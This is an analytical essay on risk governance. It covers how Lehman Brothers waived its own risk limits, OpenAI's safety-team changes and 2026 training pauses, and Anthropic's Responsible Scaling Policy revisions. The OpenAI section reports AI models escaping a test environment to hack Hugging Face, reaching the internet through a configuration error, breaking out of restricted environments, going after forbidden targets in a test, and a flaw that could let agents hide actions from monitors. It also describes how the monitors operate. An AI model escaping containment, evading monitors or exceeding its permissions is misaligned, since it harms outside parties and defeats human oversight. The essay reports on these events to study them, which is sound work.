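Antoncic recalled telling the head of the committee that reviewed these loans that the total was getting too large. He replied that he liked all the deals, and she answered that he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. Each loan might have looked reasonable on its own, but they would all become hard to sell at the same time.

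### Raising the firm-wide limit

Lehman's most important limit was a firm-wide cap on its "risk appetite". *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), Lehman's presentation to its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defined risk appetite as the revenue that the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year. Every day, staff calculated each business's risk and added up the results. If the total exceeded the limit, a committee of top executives had to decide what to do. One witness told Valukas that the committee's only option was to cut the risk immediately, but most said that it could also allow a temporary excess or raise the limit.

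For fiscal 2007, executives raised Lehman's risk limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Antoncic had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. Goldfarb's plan implied about the same figure, since growth of 15 per cent would have taken the limit to $2.65 billion, so the strategy as he had presented it accounts for only about a third of the increase. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

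Lehman used up the new limit within a few months, then raised it again to make room for one very large property deal. A third increase took the limit to $4.0 billion by December 2007, 74 per cent more than a year earlier. Valukas also reports that Lehman's average risk exceeded its limit in every month from July 2007 to February 2008, by as much as $708 million. These figures come from a chart whose title suggests that they cover only high-yield lending.

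If a bank raises a limit whenever it reaches it, the limit mostly reflects how much risk the bank has chosen to take. Yet in July 2007 Lehman's risk managers were still telling the SEC that the firm-wide limit was a hard limit, while another measure served more as a warning. They may well have believed this, since their own rules described the firm-wide limit that way.

### Assets outside the stress tests

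A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a rare but plausible disaster. Lehman ran its tests every month, using 13 or 14 scenarios that included the 1987 stock market crash and the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The tests covered shares, bonds and other assets that Lehman traded. They left out its commercial property and private equity, and the SEC knew this. The omission was reasonable when testing began in about 2005, because Lehman owned little of either.

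Lehman's stress tests became less useful, without being weakened, as the firm bought more of the assets they left out. An internal audit in February 2007 advised the firm to address its main risks, including hard-to-sell assets, but Lehman took no significant steps to do this until 2008. Until late 2007 the tests also left out, apparently by mistake, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made.

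In 2008 the risk department finally ran experimental tests that included the assets its regular tests excluded. One showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity. Another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, of which $10.9 billion came from the excluded assets. The regular tests would have captured only about a fifth of each loss. The 2008 results never reached senior management. A full test in early 2007 would probably have shown a smaller loss, because Lehman had not yet made its largest purchases, but executives could still have acted on it.

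### The Archstone deal

Lehman's commercial property group had its own risk limit, which rose from $600 million in 2006 to $720 million in 2007. One of the group's managers felt "trapped", according to a colleague's email in June 2007, because senior executives wanted more growth while the group was already over its limits. Management ended the conflict by deciding not to hold the group to any risk appetite limit.

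The group's biggest deal was for Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments. In May 2007 Lehman and a partner agreed to buy it for about $22 billion. Lehman promised $8.5 billion in loans and about $2.5 billion for an ownership stake. Most of that stake was "bridge equity", which Lehman planned to sell to other investors within months. If it couldn't sell, it would bear any fall in Archstone's value.

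Lehman's risk managers told Valukas that they had very little say in the decision. The firm did not stress-test the deal beforehand, and it does not seem to have worked out systematically how the deal would affect its risk limits. Between May and August it also left the $2.3 billion bridge stake out of its risk calculations. Including the stake would have shown immediately that Lehman was over its firm-wide limit.

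Lehman's executives did restrain the deal in another way, by making the head of the property group find partners. Bank of America agreed to buy half of the bridge equity, which roughly halved Lehman's stake. So these executives could turn down risk, but they relied on their own judgement of the deal instead of the limits.

Regulators did not stop Lehman from exceeding its risk limits either. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw part of Lehman's business, noticed the excess in its 2007 review and examined the property business in 2008. It concluded that Lehman was "materially overexposed" to commercial property, but by then Lehman already owned the property. The SEC also knew that Lehman was over its limits, but it generally left such decisions to the firm.

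### Moving the chief risk officer aside

Antoncic had argued against the larger firm-wide limit, the end of the single-deal limit and many of the leveraged loans. Her department was poorly placed to win these arguments. Valukas told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that the department reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007. SEC rules required an independent risk function. NASA's safety offices had similarly depended on the programmes they checked. In 2006, Goldfarb was responsible for both risk and investing the firm's own money, the activity Lehman most wanted to expand.

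*The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy B* (Metrick, 2019) reports that in October 2007 Lehman replaced Antoncic with an experienced deal maker who had no professional background in risk management. Press reports said that she and Michael Gelband, the head of the fixed income division, had lost their posts for opposing the build-up of risky investments. Her removal can't have caused the earlier waivers, because Lehman stopped enforcing the single-deal limit, raised the firm-wide limit and bought into Archstone while she was still chief risk officer.

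Fuld thought Gelband's objections to leveraged loans were really about who got the profits. Gelband's division carried the loans on its balance sheet but got credit for only half of the income. Fuld may have been partly right, but the investment bankers who wanted more loans got credit for the other half and bore none of the risk, so their enthusiasm deserved at least as much suspicion.

### Strategy, money and optimism

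The new strategy best explains most of these decisions. Executives stopped enforcing the single-deal limit because it was losing them the kind of business they had decided to pursue. In September 2006 a risk manager wrote privately that Goldfarb and others were pushing to take more risk in property, perhaps doubling the size of the business. A shortage of money can't explain the waivers, since Lehman reported record earnings of more than $4 billion for 2007.

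Optimism also mattered, especially after the subprime crisis began. Many other banks and some government officials also underestimated how far the crisis would spread. But a bank whose main business was still selling assets on to others would have had less reason to keep so much property, even with equally optimistic executives.

The limits were also losing authority inside the firm. In April 2007 Kentaro Umezaki, a senior manager in the fixed income division, complained by email that Fuld was encouraging growth when Lehman was close to its limits. Umezaki asked whether Lehman had any limit on loans for company buyouts, and said that people had been debating this for years. His email is better evidence than the angry emails from September 2008 because he wrote it before the strategy failed.

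### Why nobody was liable for breaking the limits

Valukas looked for colorable claims, which he defined as claims with enough credible evidence for a court to uphold them. He found none against Lehman's directors for failing to monitor its risks or against its senior officers for exceeding the risk limits.

Lehman was incorporated in Delaware, where courts generally do not second-guess business decisions, even bad ones. To win a case against the officers, Lehman's estate would have had to show that they were reckless or irrational. The directors had even more protection, because the estate would have had to prove that they had neglected their duty to monitor so badly that it amounted to disloyalty or bad faith. Such cases usually involve directors who failed to notice that managers were breaking the law. Lehman's managers had only exceeded internal limits, which the law did not require them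 to obey.

The directors had also agreed to the strategy. In January 2007 management told them about the large increase in the firm-wide limit, and later that Lehman had exceeded it. Management did not tell them that it had stopped enforcing the single-deal limit. The board's papers first mentioned in January 2008 that the stress tests left out property and private equity, and none of the directors whom Valukas asked remembered noticing this. Directors generally said they would have liked to know more about serious, lasting problems with the limits, but would not necessarily have done anything.

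The legal conclusion implies that outsiders can't rely on an internal limit if the people it binds can waive it. Breaking such a limit does not by itself give shareholders or creditors grounds to sue, however firmly the company has described it. The limit can still be useful if waivers are hard to get, because managers then have to stop and consider whether a deal is worth the risk. Lehman's top executives could approve their own exceptions without having to persuade anyone who would lose money or authority if the deal went wrong.

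Valukas found colorable claims against Fuld, three chief financial officers and the auditor, Ernst & Young, over misleading financial statements. At the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008, Lehman had temporarily removed about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet by recording short-term borrowing as sales, which made its debts look smaller relative to its capital. The claims did not concern the risk limits, although Metrick notes that Lehman had publicly described its risk controls as "meaningful constraints on its risk taking".

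### Do stronger risk departments help?

The other big investment banks also borrowed heavily, and none of them survived in the same form, so Lehman's failure doesn't show that a stronger risk department would have saved it. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether risk management makes a difference by comparing 72 publicly listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These held 78 per cent of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007.

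The index measures the strength of risk management at each company from 1994 to 2009, based mostly on its public filings. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether at least one independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. A statistical method combined the six into one score, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights.

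The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year, which was typically 4.7 per cent. Across 1995–2010, when the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the following year was 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the statistical model. For a typical company, that means an average fall of 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on those days instead of 4.7, a modest difference.

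Companies that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the size of the crisis results, which don't account for every lasting difference between companies.

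Causation is harder to establish, because a cautious bank may both avoid dangerous investments and appoint a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. The study partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of a culture that never changes, and still found the link. But a company might become more cautious after a bad year, and cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time.

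To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fact that many banks strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian crisis and a major change in US banking law. They predicted each company's later score from the changes at other companies of similar size. A change in one company's attitude shouldn't affect what its peers did, so this should isolate the effect of the controls. The link held again. The method assumes that the changes at similar-sized companies affected a company's later risk only through its own controls. That is debatable, because companies of similar size also face similar regulators and markets. The researchers think that both explanations matter and are very difficult to separate.

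It is also unclear how the stronger departments reduced risk. Companies with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities during the crisis, but this result largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the very largest companies holding disproportionately more of them.

Ellul and Yerramilli ran a smaller test that added ten investment banks, including Lehman, and still found that banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk. I think this is moderately good evidence that the rank of the chief risk officer and the work of the board's risk committee matter. But the index can't directly measure whether a bank enforces its limits. Lehman had a chief risk officer throughout, and a former managing director of another investment bank chaired its board's risk committee. The index would not have recorded Lehman's decision in late 2006 to stop enforcing its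 single-deal limit.

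## OpenAI's safety teams and Preparedness Framework, 2023–2026

Lehman's top executives could approve exceptions to their own risk limits. Similarly, OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on whether an AI model is safe enough to release, although a board committee can reverse it. Since 2023 OpenAI has broken up several safety teams and loosened parts of its safety framework. In 2026 it also twice stopped training its most advanced models while it improved its safeguards. Most of the organisations described so far did less to protect people after changing their strategy.

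### What changed in the strategy

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, for several months because it feared misuse. It later favoured iterative deployment, releasing models step by step and using the experience to make the next ones safer. It applied this approach on a huge scale when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2025 OpenAI said that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and that work on current systems was therefore the best preparation for later ones.

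This doctrine changes what safety staff are for. If AGI arrives suddenly, somebody has to work out in advance how to control it, but if it arrives gradually, engineers can fix problems as they appear in products, provided that no single failure is too bad to recover from.

OpenAI also adopted a more conventional corporate structure. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which can earn unlimited profits for investors but must also consider a public mission. The non-profit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, including that a safety committee keep the power to stop a release.

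The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns also changed. The return for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024 left out both "safely" and the phrase about money. The removal of "safely" is weak evidence of a reduced commitment to safety, because OpenAI's 2018 charter had already described the mission without the word, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the shorter wording with a commitment to safe development. The removal of the phrase about money matters more, because a company with shareholders needs to generate a return.

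In 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and it closed Sora, its video app. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was by then running at more than $40 billion a year, so falling sales can't have been the reason for the cuts.

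### Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Late that year the team had about 20 people, according to *OpenAI exodus*, a 2024 account of the resignations that followed.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised. If that is right, Superalignment lost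 much of its capacity before OpenAI dissolved it. Lehman had likewise stopped enforcing its risk limits while its chief risk officer was still in post.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. He had quit in April, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues. He was also a committed critic of the company, and had given up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise it. But Goldman names eight of the people who left, besides Sutskever and Leike, so a large loss is hard to doubt. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no staff numbers.

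Some of the Superalignment staff who stayed moved to other teams, where they could do similar work, so part of the cut was relocation. Much of the rest came from the resignations of people Kokotajlo described as "individually giving up".

### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could cope with AGI. OpenAI broke it up in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team, a handful of people who helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026, when OpenAI moved its members to other work and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August 2026.

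Neither closure shows much about OpenAI's ability to prevent harm. AGI Readiness produced advice, which was valuable only if someone with authority followed it. Despite its name, Mission Alignment seems to have been closer to internal communications than to safety engineering.

The Preparedness team is a more important case because it assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) was among the articles that repeated the report. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

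In both accounts, senior people in existing teams now look after separate risks. The accounts differ on whether several people who report to the same executive still make up a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job, though Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower post studying AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July as OpenAI moved safety back into its research division.

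So far the reorganisation is mostly a change in reporting lines. OpenAI hasn't published how many people ran Preparedness's tests before and after July, or how much computing power they had, so an outsider can't show that the team lost capacity.

### Did strategy cause these changes?

Iterative deployment alone doesn't explain the end of Superalignment very well, because OpenAI was already releasing products this way when it created the team and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Between the team's creation and its end, there was a struggle over control of the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said that this settled the matter for him, and that OpenAI was shifting towards products at the expense of safety research.

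OpenAI did not complete its restructuring until October 2025, and the order to drop side quests came later. Neither can have caused the closures of 2024, although OpenAI was already under commercial pressure before then. Both came before the reported end of Preparedness, which OpenAI described as streamlining, so this is the closest match between a declared strategy and a change to a safety team. But if everyone kept a job, the change saved little money, so OpenAI more plausibly aimed to simplify the company before a share sale than to cut costs.

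People outside the safety teams were also leaving. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including the chief revenue officer and a former finance chief. The departures of Heidecke and Achiam may partly reflect frequent reorganisations and staff exhaustion across the company.

A smaller threat can't explain any of OpenAI's cuts to its safety programmes. In April 2025 the company wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought in 2024 that the dangers of AGI were exaggerated, but OpenAI did not adopt that view.

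### Should safety staff have their own team?

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety specialists across development teams. A central safety office can issue warnings that nobody acts on, because the people building the model work elsewhere and have other priorities. Specialists who work alongside the developers can get problems fixed early. TNW, which was fairly critical of the change, points out that many security organisations have moved in the same direction for this reason.

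With safety specialists in different teams, nobody may be responsible for assessing risks together, and some of the dangers in OpenAI's framework come from combinations of abilities. A model that is good at hacking and can also work for a long time without instructions might evade its monitoring, and OpenAI would then struggle to track every other risk. Two specialists could each review one of these abilities and find it acceptable. NASA had a similar problem before the Challenger disaster, when no one put together the records of damaged seals.

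People on a team with a launch date have an incentive to judge the model ready. Working close to development doesn't have to create that incentive, as the US Navy's reactor programme shows. Because OpenAI's safety function sits inside its research division, it is not independent of research. Superalignment's experience suggests that a separate team would not be independent either if it had to ask the same managers for computing power.

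On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up of Preparedness, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the framework's highest level of danger, and it slowed its work on the model. So the reorganisation did not stop staff from raising the alarm or executives from acting on it, but they were using thresholds and tests that OpenAI had developed under the old arrangement. It will be harder to know whether scattered specialists would notice a danger that the framework doesn't already describe.

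### The April 2025 framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework has only two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help would be Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified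 them.

OpenAI said it had dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions, which is believable. The first version of the framework let it release only models that scored medium or lower with their safeguards in place. OpenAI now considers that test flawed, and an internal Safety Advisory Group instead judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably better engineering, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may still help someone who finds a way round the refusal. But a judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

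OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion as a risk. It now covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that slowly distorted people's political beliefs would not easily meet these criteria, however serious the result. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. These may well reduce manipulation, but none includes a threshold at which OpenAI has to hold back a model.

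Regulation has since brought back part of the commitment. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", which is close to what OpenAI used to call persuasion.

OpenAI disclosed most of these changes. The 2025 framework ends with a change log, which records that OpenAI removed persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less closely watched category, and decided to "deprioritize safety drills". But most people would have read the announcement instead. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a set of "targeted improvements" and doesn't mention the drills. The announcement lists nuclear risks among new areas of research without explaining that OpenAI used to track them.

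The most disputed addition allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for the relevant kind of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

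The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less if a criminal can get the same help from another company's model. This can be true of a chatbot that gives advice on weapons, but it is much less true of a model that might escape control, because a second escaped model adds to the danger of the first. Staying "more protective" than a careless competitor is also a weak requirement, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. If every developer had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards after another did. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause, so for now it weakens only the company's written commitment.

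The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can overrule the leadership, a check that Lehman's risk limits lacked in practice. The strength of this check depends on how much the board's safety committee learns and how often it is willing to use this power.

### Stopping and restarting in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. The incident and the findings about Astra led OpenAI to delay a good deal of work. OpenAI described the delays on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the delayed work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

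| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | After the July incident | Two weeks later |
| The largest planned run | After the July incident | 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | By 7 August | In stages |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Summer 2026 | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Training of the most advanced models | About 20 September | 1 October |

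OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept for the pause itself, because OpenAI's own post names the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind its work, and a later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes pausing training after the incident to secure its systems.

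The framework probably mattered more for Astra. OpenAI paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. This is one of the clearest examples of an if-then commitment changing what a developer does.

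Whether OpenAI fully kept the commitment is less clear. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified Critical safeguards, but it continued work that met its new rules while still defining some of them. OpenAI could answer that it did not confirm the rating until 1 September, and that the rules it applied in the meantime were the safeguards. The framework is too vague to settle this. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was finished. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

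The pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, and the company limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

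In late September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI was worried that it would act without permission. Holding back a nearly finished product is expensive for a company that wants to sell shares, so the delay is good evidence that safety staff could still affect a launch. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, to a small group of vetted customers.

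### What the new monitoring can do

Before July, OpenAI had some monitoring, but mostly for the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by 杨, says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted the company had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in the test that went wrong because it underestimated the system. The extra coverage is therefore a gain, even where the tools are not new.

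Simple detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives them a rule for stopping work, which may be more useful than a separate office.

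Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as OpenAI needs to run the models it monitors, not counting training. This figure isn't comparable with the 20 per cent promised to Superalignment, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system switched on. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, since the designers knew what had happened. In the September escape, which is better evidence, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

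Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test based on the July incident. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting ways to cheat. Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Both ran without their usual safeguards against cyber misuse, so the difference reflects the models themselves.

Most of these results come from OpenAI, and there are reasons to be careful with them. The company disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in an earlier review that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training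 after security overhaul* (2026) covered their findings. OpenAI's agents also found ways out of its restricted environments during the second pause, which the company repaired before restarting.

### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on the largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety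 agreement with four firms*).

This is far more than outsiders had before. The team that investigated OpenAI after the July incident got six days on site and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it all.

But the agreements don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves which staff Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, as Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, complained in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages would show whether staff felt able to object to a launch.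 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo secured some useful rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unflattering. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. The blog describes the programme as welcome but still a retreat from Altman's promise. For now, it seems fair to count the agreements as both new protective capacity and a broken promise.

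### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the beginning of October and explained why in The Atlantic. In a passage quoted by Mint, Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

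OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

OpenAI's reply is accurate but doesn't fully answer the criticism. Robinson objected to waiting for problems and then solving them, and most of the measures OpenAI listed came after its models had broken into other people's systems. The criticism is really of iterative deployment, because learning from experience looks careless to anyone who thinks one of the problems could be a disaster. Robinson had seen the safety work from the inside and gave up a senior post, so the essay deserves some weight, though it is mostly a judgement about culture and can't show how much testing OpenAI did. California's attorney general made a similar accusation in a lawsuit that November, citing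 80 incidents, but no court has tested it yet.

OpenAI can probably detect and stop a misbehaving model faster than it could in early 2026. This doesn't replace what it lost with Superalignment, which was meant to work out how to control systems much more capable than today's. OpenAI wrote in September that monitoring can't substitute for well-aligned models as models become more capable. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved researchers and computing power towards safety in August, but OpenAI has not published figures showing whether more people work on that longer-term problem now than in 2023.

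## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a kind of commitment that Anthropic, one of its main competitors, had pioneered and then partly abandoned. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026, though it expected new risks to keep emerging.

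### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which were essentially chatbots. ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Its deployment standard was meant to stop users from misusing a model. Its security standard was meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

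Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards ready if a model reached the abilities that called for them. If it couldn't, it would pause development and release, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance group GovAI. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

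Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need. For those levels, its promise to pause depended on requirements it had not yet written.

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the theory behind the original policy. If the company could not launch a model until certain safeguards worked, staff who wanted to launch it would have a reason to help finish them. Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy in a "race to the top", and that the copies would become industry standards or laws. It also expected the thresholds to help it persuade governments and other companies that everyone needed stronger safeguards. Once a model could help make a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would have evidence to show them.

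The theory also relied on governments. Anthropic already thought it might be unable to meet some later requirements alone, such as stopping a hostile state from misusing its models, but it hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

This strategy contained a conflict from the start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the race to the top works much better if the company leading it is at the frontier, according to a reply to critics that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But a company that has to stay at the frontier can't easily pause for long.

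### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the rewrite, mostly to make it more flexible, and explains each revision in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It turned the threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate on their own into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no longer triggered ASL-3. But it also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

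Anthropic had already broken the original rules in small ways. Its page of policy updates, last revised in April (Anthropic, 2026), lists four shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought this risk was low, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

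In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change is reasonable as engineering, but it meant Anthropic could reach ASL-3 without having decided how it would recognise a model that needed ASL-4.

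The most awkward revision came on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into use. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the ASL-3 security standard had to cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing model weights.

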